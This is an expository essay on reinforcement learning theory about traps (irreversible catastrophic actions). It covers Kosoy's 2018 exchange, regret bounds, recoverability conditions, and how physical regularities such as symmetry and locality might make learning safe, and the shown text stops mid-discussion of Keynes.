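# How locality, symmetry, dissipation and statistical averaging help agents learn without falling into traps

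## Traps, learnability and the 2018 list of regularities

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a learner can do in a world it does not know at the start. Most of its guarantees rely on trial and error, in which the learner tries its options, sees the results, and drops the bad ones. This works poorly when some options are traps, meaning actions that can do permanent harm in a single try. For example, a forager who tests unfamiliar plants by eating them may not survive the first test, and no shape or colour is common to all poisonous plants. People, other organisms and societies meet traps all the time, yet many have learned a great deal and survived.

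One proposed explanation is that traps are rarer, or easier to see coming, in the physical world than in an arbitrary one because its laws are the same everywhere, causes act on what is near them, effects fade, and large outcomes depend on averages. The proposal comes from a 2018 online exchange about Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo introduces her as an independent researcher supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker.

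### Environments, regret and learnable classes

The exchange uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, based on the history of actions and observations so far. A policy gives the probability of each of the agent's actions, based on the same history. In the simplest kind of environment, called a Markov decision process (MDP), the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

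Rewards come in over time, so comparing two policies requires some way of adding them up. The usual way is discounting. One picks a number $\gamma$ slightly below 1 and gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$. The value of a policy is then the expected size of

$$(1-\gamma)\,(r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots)$$

The factor in front turns the sum into a weighted average of the rewards at each step, so an agent that receives +1 forever has value 1 whatever $\gamma$ is. The agent's horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead it looks, is about $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps for a discount of 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. To study very patient agents, theorists let $\gamma$ approach 1.

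Regret is the value a learner loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Some regret is usually unavoidable because the learner has to explore. A set of environments is a learnable class if a single learning method makes the average regret per step go to zero in every one of them as the horizon grows. The method may depend on the horizon, for instance by exploring longer when there is more time to use what it learns, but it can't depend on which environment is the real one.

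Suppose there are two levers. One pays 1 at every pull and the other pays nothing, and the learner does not know which is which. It pulls each once and stays with the one that paid. That costs at most one unit of reward, ever, which over $T$ steps comes to $1/T$ per step. The two possible worlds form a learnable class. (A class with a single member is learnable trivially: the method is to do whatever is best in that world.)

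A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the possible environments before observing anything. A Bayesian agent updates these probabilities as evidence comes in and follows the policy with the highest expected value under them. Maximizing expected value is a weaker standard than learnability, because even the highest achievable expected value may be low.

### What counts as a trap

Kosoy defines a trap as an action that lowers the best expected value the agent can reach, and still does so as $\gamma$ approaches 1, when the agent is very patient. Every situation has at least one action that is not a trap, since the best action loses nothing. An action that causes only a temporary setback, however unpleasant, is not a trap, because the setback's effect on value becomes negligible for a patient enough agent. Because the values are expectations, a one-in-ten chance of permanent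 ruin makes an action a trap if a safe alternative exists.

In the exchange, a commenter had understood a trap as a set of states with no way out. By the second law of thermodynamics, a closed system never returns from a state of high entropy (roughly, disorder) to one of low entropy, so on that reading any world with thermodynamics would be full of traps. Kosoy replied that whether something is a trap depends on the loss relative to the alternatives. The heat death of the universe, a final state with no usable energy, may be inescapable, but it is not a trap if every action leads to it.

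She also pointed out a problem with this definition. An agent with unlimited patience gives almost all its weight to the time after the heat death of the universe, when every policy does equally well. For that agent nothing is a trap, not even killing everyone tomorrow. The definition therefore needs a second version with $\gamma$ held fixed, in which a trap is an action that loses a substantial fraction of the attainable value.

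The second version doesn't sharply separate traps from other mistakes, as Kosoy acknowledged. If a mistake brings −1 per step instead of +1 for 1,000 steps and then wears off, the agent loses about 1.26 out of a possible 2 at $\gamma = 0.999$, but only 0.002 at $\gamma = 0.999999$. Whether the mistake is a trap therefore depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The fixed-discount version is the relevant one for anyone who cares about a lifetime or a few centuries rather than eternity.

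### The two buttons

Kosoy used a panel with two buttons to illustrate how traps hinder learning. One button sends the agent to heaven and the other to hell, permanently, and the agent can only find out which is which by pressing one. If it presses neither within a minute, it goes to hell.

Heaven gives a reward of +1 per step and hell gives −1. In world X, button A leads to heaven and button B to hell, and in world Y the buttons are swapped. The learner sees the same things in both worlds until it presses a button, so whatever method it uses, it presses A with the same probability $p$ in both. In X its expected reward per step is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. An agent that knew which world it was in would get 1, so the learner's loss is $2(1-p)$. In Y the loss is $2p$. The two losses add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more.

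Tossing a coin gives a loss of 1 in both worlds, and any other choice of $p$ lowers the loss in one world but raises it in the other. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the loss recurs at every step. More computing power doesn't help either, because the learner lacks information. It finds out which world it is in only when it can no longer use that knowledge. In the lever example, the learner knew just as little at the start and also found out which world it was in from one observation, but it could then go back and pull the other lever.

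So no learnable class can contain both X and Y. Both are computable environments: a computer program (a very short one, here) could generate their observations and rewards. The class of all computable environments is therefore not learnable. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, maximises expected reward under a prior that gives every computable environment some probability, with more for the simpler ones. Because this class is not learnable, AIXI has no general guarantee of low regret. If a Bayesian agent considers X and Y equally likely, its expected loss is $\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot 2p=1$ for every $p$, so it has no reason to prefer either button.

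Kosoy noticed that whether an action is a trap depends on how one divides the uncertainty between the agent's ignorance and real chance in the world. If a fair coin inside the example's environment decides which button leads to heaven, the agent faces the same odds as before. But there is now only one environment, and even an agent that knew its rule from the start could do no better than even chances. Regret is therefore zero, and neither button is a trap. Low regret doesn't guarantee safety, since an agent with zero regret can still end up in hell half the time.

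### Where the list came from

Kosoy's agenda aims at a mathematical theory of intelligence that would allow proofs about the behaviour of advanced AI systems. She wanted those proofs to establish bounds on regret, but traps are an obstacle. Her partial remedy in 2018 was to let the learner occasionally hand control to an advisor who already knows the dangers. Work on the agenda continues, and her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, sets out its key problems, the insights so far and the known directions for further work.

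Kosoy also saw that this might only move the difficulty elsewhere. The parents learned about the dangers from earlier generations, but, as she put it, the recursion must end somewhere. Humanity as a whole, treated as a single learner, had no advisor. Human DNA holds some knowledge that evolution acquired, but evolution also works by trial and error, and it too had to avoid destroying everything.

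Her tentative answer was that humanity happens to live in a relatively favourable environment and knows this on some level. A single person or small group would find it hard to lead the whole species into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate on the same unusual experiment at once. The two sides disputed whether human history supports this. They agreed that a learner needs to assume something about its environment, but disagreed about the kind of assumption.

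Kosoy sketched a prior that gives extra weight to environments in which the agent would do well. A commenter called this a hack, saying that such an agent assumes the world is good to it "in general in a magical fashion". The commenter compared this to assuming that things end up lower than one expected, instead of having a theory of gravity. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Someone who merely expects things to end up lower can't tell a staircase from a cliff, while a theory of gravity predicts how hard the landing will be in each case. Similarly, a general assumption of good fortune doesn't let an agent distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

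A more radical option was to give up on the guarantee. One could leave both button worlds in the prior, accept that no method does well in both, and look for a prior that happens to suit our universe. Evolution selects the priors that work from among many, which explains how an animal can be well adapted. Kosoy replied that it should not be a coincidence that intelligence works in this world, and that agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds. The other side eventually granted part of this. Evolution can explain how an animal came to have a good prior, but the existence of a simple prior that does well in our universe, for a creature with limited computing power, still needs explaining.

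### The nine observations

The commenter offered nine observations about our universe as the beginnings of something like a theory of gravity for traps. In brief:

1. Physical laws are the same across space and time.
2. Physical laws are local in space, so that what happens at a place depends directly only on what is close by.
3. The predictable effects of a local action usually stay local, and most effects dissipate after a while, for example into heat. The commenter counted the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance ends up changing the weather, as evidence for this and not against it: many effects are unpredictable, so one can treat them statistically, as physicists treat heat.
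4. Where a small change does have big and predictable effects, as in a computer, there is often an agent that worked to create and maintain the arrangement, and at least some agents can understand important things about how it works.
5. Some partly dissipated effects are statistical. Long after an earthquake, what matters is how much production it disrupted and how much health it cost.
6. An agent's origin is evidence about its world. Evolution favoured genes that helped their carriers survive and reproduce, and engineers give an AI system code, including a prior, that they expect to be useful.
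7. Where there are many copies of an agent, different copies can try different strategies, and the successful ones can take over the resources of those that failed.
8. Some phenomena behave alike at different sizes. A city resembles a nation in many ways, so small things can serve as models of big ones.
9. Nearby agents who share an agent's interests will mostly try to help it, as parents do when they make a child's surroundings safe.

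Five of these regularities are physical in a broad sense: uniform laws, local causes, fading effects, statistical effects and likeness across sizes. The other four (engineered systems, informative origins, competing copies and helpful neighbours) come from agents. The division is slightly imprecise. Cities and nations consist of agents, though nobody designed the resemblance between them, and evolution is an agent only in a loose sense.

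The sorting matters because of Kosoy's regress. A helpful parent, or an engineer who writes a good prior, can protect a newcomer only after learning about the dangers and surviving them. Such features pass safety on but don't explain where it first came from. Competing copies don't need to know anything in advance, but they help only if the others survive when one fails, which requires the damage to stay local. So most of the explanation has to come from the physical features.

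The commenter claimed to have only a reasonable starting point, without an elegant theory. Kosoy found the principles reasonable overall and read several of them (locality, dissipation and the presence of other agents) as special cases of a single condition, that the environment is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole as long as nobody disturbs it too much.

### Removing a trap and predicting it

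A regularity can help a learner either by removing traps or by making them predictable from safe experience. Small changes to the button panel show the difference.

Suppose first that hell is temporary. A wrong press brings −1 per step for 100 steps, and then the panel comes back. The agent ends up with 200 units less reward than one that was in heaven all along. Averaged over 1,000 steps, the loss is 0.2 per step, and over a million steps it is 0.0002. Worlds X and Y now form a learnable class because the trap is gone, even though the learner can predict the result of its first press no better than before. Dissipation would help in this way if it actually erased the effects of bad actions.

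Suppose hell is permanent again, but a toy panel sits beside the real one. The toy's buttons give a reward of +1 or −1 once and do nothing else. If both panels have the same wiring, the learner can press A on the toy, see what happens, and then press the right button on the real panel, all within the minute. The learner loses at most a couple of units of reward on the experiment and avoids the trap, which is as deadly as before.

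Without the assumption that the panels match, there are four possible worlds, because the toy and the real panel can each be wired in two ways. The toy then carries no information about the real panel, and the earlier argument applies again, with its loss of at least 1 per step. The assumption helps by ruling out the two worlds in which the panels differ. Uniform laws and likeness across sizes could make real traps predictable in the same way, by justifying inferences from low-stakes cases to high-stakes ones. Locality could also make traps predictable, by letting an experimenter test something dangerous in a small, closed-off place, and it may keep one member's mistake from ruining the whole group.

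The agent's beliefs matter in both cases. A learner gains nothing from the toy's matching panels unless it expects them to match. An agent with the wrong prior may fail to learn even in an environment with no traps, a problem Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia". If an agent thinks it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, it never lifts the arm and so never learns that the movement is harmless. Her hypothesis therefore included both a favourable environment and an agent that in some sense knows it is in one.

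Regularities that remove traps also fail under different conditions from regularities that make traps predictable. Fading effects stop protecting an agent once it can do damage large enough not to fade. Prediction from safe cases fails when the dangerous case differs from all of them in a way the agent had no chance to observe. For example, practice on the toy panel would not reveal that the real panel was wired the opposite way.

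## What an environment must be like for a learner to recover from mistakes

Theorists who prove low regret usually assume, in some form, that an agent can always recover from a mistake, as someone who pulls the wrong lever can go back and pull the other one. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022), for example, explicitly assumes this for a single wrong action. Mathematical versions of the assumption differ in what the agent must be able to get back to, and how fast. If features of physics explain why learning works in our world, they must make at least one of these versions roughly true.

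### Getting from any state to any other

The simplest versions apply to MDPs with finitely many states. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second in a finite expected number of steps. The agent needn't know this policy. A connected town with two-way streets is communicating for a driver.

An MDP is ergodic, in the strict sense used here, if every policy eventually visits every state. This is a much stronger condition, since our driver would have to pass through every street even while trying to circle one block. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses "ergodic" for the weaker property that a suitable policy can reach every state.

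A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. Childhood is such a state, since nobody can return to it. Leaving it isn't a trap, because no policy avoids leaving. The best long-run average reward is still the same from every starting state, as *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out.

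The two-button panel meets none of these conditions, since there is no route between heaven and hell. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) uses "multichain" MDPs, which can have several such separate regions, to model actions that an agent can't undo. Dai then lets the learner choose to reset, which in effect provides the missing way back from outside the environment, and measures how safely it learns by counting the resets.

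### How the way back enters the regret

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard it is to get around an MDP by its diameter:

$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb E\big[T(s'\mid \pi,s)\big]$$

Here $T(s'\mid\pi,s)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $s$ to state $s'$. $D$ is the longest expected travel time from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. It is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating.

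The UCRL2 algorithm is given the number of states and actions, but not where the actions lead or what rewards they give. It keeps a set of MDPs that fit the observations so far, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. When it has used some action in some state as often in the current episode as in all earlier episodes combined, it starts a new episode and recalculates. This optimistic choice of MDP leads the learner to try untested actions that might be excellent. If the results are poor, the optimistic MDPs drop out of the set.

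This would be a terrible way to choose wild plants to eat. It works in a communicating MDP because the worst outcome of an experiment is a trip back of about $D$ steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, $S$ states and $A$ actions per state, the regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Divided by $T$, this goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the communicating MDPs of a given size form a learnable class. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that the dependence on $D$ is partly unavoidable. For any algorithm, and for large enough $S$, $A$, $D$ and $T$, there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$.

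A two-state example shows what happens as the way back gets harder. In the good state, "stay" pays 1 and keeps the agent there, while "leave" pays nothing and moves it to the bad state. In the bad state nothing pays. "Wait" keeps the agent there, and "climb" returns it to the good state with probability $p$. Climbing takes $1/p$ steps on average and the trip down takes one, so $D=1/p$ and the bound becomes

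$$\frac{68}{p}\sqrt{2\,T\log(T/\delta)}$$

It grows without limit as $p$ goes to zero. Jaksch and colleagues also give a formula for the number of steps after which UCRL2's average regret is guaranteed to be small. For regret below 0.1 per step with 95% probability, the formula gives about 4.6 billion steps when $p=0.1$ and about 63 trillion when $p=0.001$. These are worst-case figures for any MDP of this size and diameter, and a learner in this world would need far fewer steps. Still, the learner loses $1+1/p$ units of reward on average each time it tries "leave", and this loss also grows without limit as $p$ goes to zero.

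For every $p$ above zero, the average regret eventually goes to zero, but no single horizon is long enough for all of these worlds. If $p=0.0001$, an agent that slips into the bad state with 1,000 steps left has less than a 10% chance of getting out in that time. For that agent, "leave" is a trap in the fixed-discount sense, even though the MDP is communicating. At $p=0$ the diameter is infinite and there is no guarantee. So return must be quick compared with the time the agent has, as well as physically possible.

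The reward a learner loses through a mistake matters more than whether it can get back to the same state. Suppose the bad state gives a reward of 0.99 per step instead of nothing, and $p=0.01$. The diameter is still 100, but a stay in the bad state now loses only about one unit of reward in total. In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) replaced the diameter with the span $H$, the largest difference in total long-run reward between starting in one state and starting in another. Their regret bound is $HS\sqrt{AT}$ up to constants and logarithmic factors, and it also covers weakly communicating MDPs, whose diameter may be infinite. However, the learner has to know an upper limit on $H$ beforehand or accept a bound that grows faster with the number of states. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) also measures difficulty by the span, and aims for the best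 possible regret with an algorithm that is practical to run.

### Catching up without returning

Real learners aren't given a list of states, and in the general setting an environment's next response may depend on the whole history. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, looked for classes of such environments in which an agent can recover from early mistakes. They argued that the agent needn't recover the exact state as long as it can regain high rewards.

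They developed this into two conditions. The weaker one, which Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, call recoverability, is that after any possible history $z_{<k}$ there is a policy $p$ with

$$\mathbf P\big(\overline V(\nu,p)=\overline V^{*}\mid z_{<k}\big)=1$$

Here $\nu$ is the environment and $\overline V$ is the upper limit of the average reward, the highest level it keeps coming back to. The best such level that any policy achieves is $\overline V^{*}$. The condition means that no finite series of mistakes puts this best level out of reach.

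Ryabko and Hutter showed that for any countable (listable) class of recoverable environments, there is a single policy whose average reward gets arbitrarily close to the best possible again and again in every environment in the class. The policy may do badly between those times.

In one example, no policy can avoid this. There are two actions, $a$ and $b$. In the plain world, $a$ always gives a reward of 1 and $b$ always gives 0. In the other worlds, $a$ also gives 1, but $b$ gives 2 once the agent has at some point chosen $b$ more times in a row than it has chosen $a$ in total. Each of these worlds also requires a different minimum number of $a$'s. All of them are recoverable, since an agent that has wasted any amount of time can still unlock the reward of 2 and receive it forever.

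Suppose a learner in the plain world has chosen $a$ a million times. To find out whether $b$ would ever be rewarded, it has to choose $b$ more than a million times in a row without reward, which lowers its average reward to about one half. One test is not enough, because in some of the remaining worlds the minimum number of $a$'s is higher still. If the learner keeps testing, its average repeatedly falls to about one half, but if it stops, it misses the reward of 2 in some world where that reward was available. Recoverability alone is therefore not enough for learning, because repairing each mistake takes as long as everything that came before it.

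Value-stability, the stronger condition, limits how much a repair may cost. For every history $z_{<k}$ there must be a policy $p$ such that

$$\mathbf P\Big(r^{\nu}_{k..k+n}-r^{p\nu}_{k..k+n}>d_\nu(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\ \Big|\ z_{<k}\Big)\le\varphi_\nu(n,\varepsilon)$$

Ryabko and Hutter explain value-stability by comparing two people. Person B has acted optimally from the start and can expect to earn $r^{\nu}_{k..k+n}$ from step $k$ to step $k+n$. Person A has made $k$ possibly bad moves, then realises what the environment is like and acts well, earning $r^{p\nu}_{k..k+n}$ over the same steps. The environment is value-stable if A earns almost as much as B, with a shortfall $d_\nu$ that grows more slowly than $k$. For example, a loss that grows as the square root of $k$ is acceptable, and would be a thousand after a million bad steps. A loss of half a million would not be acceptable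 if losses kept growing in proportion to $k$. The chance of a larger loss, $\varphi_\nu$, has to shrink fast enough that its sum over all $n$ is finite, and the same limit must hold for every history.

For any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in all of them. The policy keeps a working hypothesis about which environment it is in and occasionally acts on another that predicts higher reward. If that reward doesn't come, it rejects the other hypothesis. Value-stability ensures that these experiments take up a vanishing share of its time.

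All finite communicating MDPs are value-stable. Ryabko and Hutter also derived value-stability from a mixing condition, which requires events $k$ steps apart in the reward sequence to become nearly independent, at a certain rate, as $k$ grows. This condition isn't sufficient by itself, although it looks like a mathematical counterpart of effects that fade. The rewards in hell satisfy it because they are −1 at every step. The proof also assumes that the agent can catch up in expected reward, which it can't do in hell.

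The restriction to countable classes also matters. Suppose the agent only has to predict a sequence of symbols, and its predictions have no effect on what comes next. Such environments have no traps and are all value-stable. But for any prediction method there is a sequence on which it is wrong at every step, so the class of all sequences is not learnable. Value-stability is also not necessary for learnability. If we remove the plain world from the example with $a$ and $b$, the remaining worlds are learnable, although none is value-stable.

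If an environment contains traps, Ryabko and Hutter can still guarantee, under similar conditions, the average reward that remains attainable after any sequence of actions. For the two-button panel, this is the reward in hell, so the guarantee is useless there.

### Recovery within the agent's horizon

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define recoverability differently, for agents that discount future rewards. Their condition is

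$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb E^{\pi^*_\nu}_{\nu}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb E^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

Here $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the best discounted value still attainable after the history $h_{<t}$, and $\pi^*_\nu$ is the optimal policy. The formula compares an agent that was optimal from the start with one that followed some other policy $\pi$ until step $t$ and then switched to acting optimally. The difference between the values they can still attain must vanish as $t$ grows, for any $\pi$, however bad.

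Leike and colleagues show that in an environment that meets this condition, the average regret per step goes to zero if two other requirements hold. First, the agent's discount weights must always be positive and never increase, and its horizon must grow more slowly than the time elapsed. Second, the agent must come to act optimally on average from wherever it finds itself, because a forgiving environment doesn't help an agent that never tries anything, like the one that is afraid to lift its arm. Thompson sampling meets the second requirement for any countable class of environments. In this method, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for one horizon as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again.

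This is consistent with the example of $a$ and $b$, where recoverability was not enough, because those worlds are recoverable in Ryabko and Hutter's sense but not in Leike and colleagues' sense, which uses the horizon to account for the speed of recovery. In those worlds, an agent that has chosen $a$ for $t$ steps needs about $t$ more steps to catch up, which is far beyond a horizon that grows more slowly than $t$.

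The condition becomes very strict under ordinary geometric discounting with a fixed $\gamma$. Such an agent looks the same distance ahead at every age, so a delay of ten steps always costs it the same share of its remaining value. In the two-state example, an agent in the bad state loses a share

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}$$

of the value it would have in the good state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=0.1$ that is about 9%, at step ten as at step one million. The condition says this loss must go to zero, so the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery as time passes. Even a certain return on the next step ($p=1$) leaves a loss of 1%, so no fixed value of $p$ satisfies it.

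Letting the horizon grow with the agent's age avoids this. Leike and colleagues give the example of the weights $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, which make an agent look roughly ten times as far ahead when it is a hundred times as old. With $p=0.1$, the same slip then loses the agent about 5% at step 10,000 and about 0.5% at step one million. Weakly communicating environments with finitely many states then satisfy the condition, even if the agent can't observe the states directly. So whether an environment counts as recoverable depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks, as was also true of traps.

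### Agents that have to try everything

Without any such condition, learning can be deadly. Cohen and colleagues consider agents that are "strongly asymptotically optimal", meaning that in every computable environment, the gap between the best value attainable from the agent's current position and the value it actually gets goes to zero with probability 1. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the best attainable value drops if the agent falls into a trap. An agent that can never escape a terrible state still counts as optimal if it does as well as is possible there.

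Cohen and colleagues proved that if such an agent lives in an environment without a heaven, then with probability 1 every event either happens to it or becomes inaccessible. An environment has no heaven if no course of action brings the agent's value close to the maximum and keeps it there. An event remains accessible if a recognisable situation keeps coming up in which following some fixed, computable course of action for a fixed number of steps would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon>0$. Otherwise, it becomes inaccessible. For the agent's own destruction, the result means that the agent is either eventually destroyed or reaches a point after which it has no real opportunity to destroy itself.

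The first step of the proof is that the agent must try every course of action infinitely often. Suppose it stopped trying one of them. Among the computable environments there is one that has looked exactly the same so far, but in which the next attempt leads to near-maximal reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it would never make that attempt in the second environment either, and it would stay far below the best value there. This would break the promise of optimality in every environment. (If the agent already had near-maximal reward, it could afford to ignore the possibility, which is why the theorem assumes there is no heaven.)

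The second step is to calculate how the risk accumulates over repeated attempts. If each attempt carries at least a 1% chance of destruction, the agent has at most about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. With infinitely many attempts, the chance of survival is zero.

Cohen and colleagues call becoming unable to destroy oneself "incapacitation", because for a capable agent in the real world it would mean a huge loss of ability, since even a pen gives a person some capacity for self-harm. The term seems right for agents like us, though they acknowledge that a chess program is not incapacitated just because no move can destroy it.

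The theorem concerns an infinite run, so it doesn't show that every curious agent dies soon. Some of the known agents of this kind explore less and less often. The theorem also depends on the agent giving some credence to every computable environment. An agent that gives no credence to worlds where jumping off a cliff leads to paradise has no reason to jump. But an agent can't safely rule out such worlds just by assuming that it can recover from any mistake in its own. Cohen and colleagues object to the usual ergodicity assumption because an algorithm that wrongly assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically, whereas one that wrongly assumes noise follows a bell curve often fails only slightly. They propose leaving the exploring to a mentor.

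### Averages over many agents and over one life

In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call a reward process ergodic if the average over many agents at one time equals the average over time for a single agent. When the two differ, a policy that looks good when averaged over many agents may ruin almost every agent that follows it.

They describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. It makes 99 successful deliveries on average, worth 8,910 points, while the safe robot can keep earning forever.

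In this case, the safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip onwards if expected rewards are added up over many trips instead of considered one trip at a time, so the problem isn't really the use of expected values. Their coin game better shows how expected values can mislead an agent. The agent starts with 100 units and bets everything on each toss, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Its expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But one head and one tail together multiply its wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so an agent with equally many of each loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is over 13,000 units, but the typical agent has about half a unit. No single bet is a trap as defined here, because the definition uses expected values, yet nearly every agent that keeps betting this way is ruined.

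Baumann and colleagues also argue that a learner needs less than strict ergodicity, the condition that every policy reaches every state. For their purposes, it is enough that there is a unique optimal policy, that this policy settles into a single recurring set of states, and that every state is escapable, meaning that the agent can leave it and reach that set. A state in which the robot has been destroyed is not escapable. Some bad policies may still keep the agent in a poor region for as long as it follows them, provided that it can get out by switching to a better one.

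### What the conditions leave out

Escapability is probably the closest of these conditions to the ordinary idea of recovering from a mistake. Like the others, though, it is defined in terms of abstract states or histories, without reference to space, matter or energy. In the two-state example, the world has a finite diameter when $p=0.001$ and contains a trap when $p=0$, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect the first rather than the second. A learner that has never left the good state will have seen the same things in either world.

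It is also unclear what should count as a state in the physical world. If a state is the exact arrangement of every particle, an agent has no practical way to return to an earlier one, and the diameter is infinite or too large for the bounds to be useful. If a state is a coarser description, such as being fed and healthy, recovery is much more plausible, which is the idea behind effective reversibility. But then we have to explain why such a coarse description is enough to predict what happens next, and why an agent can usually return to the good states within its lifetime. Ryabko and Hutter avoid the problem of choosing states, but they still have to assume that the agent can catch up.

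## Laws that are the same at every place and time

The first item on the 2018 list is that physical laws are the same across space and time. If so, a learner doesn't have to rely only on its own experience, because what happened elsewhere or in the past may show what would happen here and now.

"Symmetry in time" can mean two things. Translation invariance means that the laws are the same at every place and time, so the same experiment always gives the same result, or the same odds. Time-reversal symmetry means that the laws permit every process to run backwards. A film of colliding billiard balls, for example, looks natural in either direction. A world can have one symmetry without the other. A rule that friction slows every sliding object can be the same every day, but it doesn't permit the reverse process, in which objects at rest start sliding by themselves. Conversely, if gravity had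 weakened steadily until the year 2000 and strengthened at the same pace since, any history run backwards around that year would still be possible, but stones would fall differently in different years.

The list names translation invariance, which can make traps predictable. Time-reversal symmetry sounds as if it should remove traps, but it doesn't.

### Many observations of one law

List and Pivato (2019), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics and the philosophy of science*, consider an observer who sees only one history of the world. Suppose that if the world is in state $x$ at time 5, it will be in state $y$ at time 6. The observer gets one chance to check this, and the result has no bearing on any other time. List and Pivato call such a fact a "brute necessity", even if it holds in every possible history. But if $y$ follows $x$ at all times, every occurrence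 of $x$ is another test of the same rule, and the observer can use the rule to make predictions.

Now let $x$ be eating a certain berry and $y$ be death. In a world of brute necessities, yesterday's death is no reason to avoid the berry today. If the rule holds at every place and time, everyone who hears of one death has a reason to avoid the berry. The berry is still deadly, but people don't have to discover this separately in each place and each year.

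*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, by the physicist Wigner (1960), makes a similar point about science as a whole. Its example is Galileo's discovery that two rocks dropped at the same time from the same height land at the same time. This is true everywhere on Earth and at all times, and without invariance of this kind, Wigner wrote, "physics would not be possible". The world is too complicated to predict as a whole, so people have to look for regularities in parts of it, and they could hardly find any if the regularities changed with every place and date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003), scientists have assumed that space and time are uniform since modern science began, usually without stating it as a principle.

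Newton used one law of gravitation to connect the path of a thrown rock with the orbit of the moon, which nobody could experiment on. Wigner notes that Newton could verify the law only to within about 4%, but that it later proved accurate to within less than a ten-thousandth of a percent.

Laws that only give probabilities are harder to learn from a single history. List and Pivato show that the observer then needs the system to be ergodic in yet another sense: any condition that holds either at all times or at no time in a given history must have probability 0 or 1. The frequency of an event in one history then almost certainly approaches its true probability. A series of coin tosses meets this requirement, but a single fair toss at the beginning of time that puts everyone in heaven or hell forever does not. The laws would be the same every day, yet an observer in heaven would see only heaven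 and put its chance at 100% instead of 50%. So a long record of survival may be poor evidence about the odds of a permanent disaster.

### What a harmless copy must share

The learner with the toy panel could avoid hell because both panels had the same wiring. An exact copy of the real panel, including its connections to heaven and hell, would be just as dangerous to test, so a harmless spare has to differ from it. Instead of those connections, the spare might have a green lamp that lights up when the real panel would open heaven and a red lamp that lights up when the real panel would open hell.

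For a test on the spare panel to show what the original's buttons do, each button must connect to the same output in both panels. Making the spare harmless must not have altered these connections, and the learner must know which lamp stands for which destination. The test must also leave the original panel unchanged. The panels can differ in everything else, including location, age, colour and what happens to the person who presses a button.

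Translation invariance guarantees only that identical wiring behaves identically in two places. The two panels may be wired differently, so the learner also has to assume that the differences between them don't matter. Wigner treats the irrelevance of most conditions as a separate kind of invariance. Galileo's rocks fall the same way whether or not it is raining and no matter who drops them. Physics would also be impossible without this invariance, but Wigner points out that no general principle expresses it. Experimenters have to find out in each field which conditions matter.

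Low-risk tests of real dangers rely heavily on the differences between the test and the real situation being irrelevant. Birds can eat the berries of deadly nightshade, which are poisonous to people. A forager who concluded from watching the birds that the berries were safe would have overlooked a relevant difference between birds and people, even though the same laws of chemistry apply to both.

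Suppose the two panels have the same wiring with probability $q$. A learner that follows the lamps then has an expected loss of $2(1-q)$ per step. This is 1 when $q=\tfrac12$, the same as without a spare, and 0.02 when $q=0.99$, however long the horizon. Pressing the buttons on the spare again doesn't reduce this loss, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether the original has the same wiring.

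### Why the learner must expect regularities

The learner could examine other pairs of panels and, if they all matched, might conclude that this pair matches too. This inference works only if the learner already thought it possible that panels generally match. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that repeated observations can support a generalization only if the generalization had some probability to begin with.

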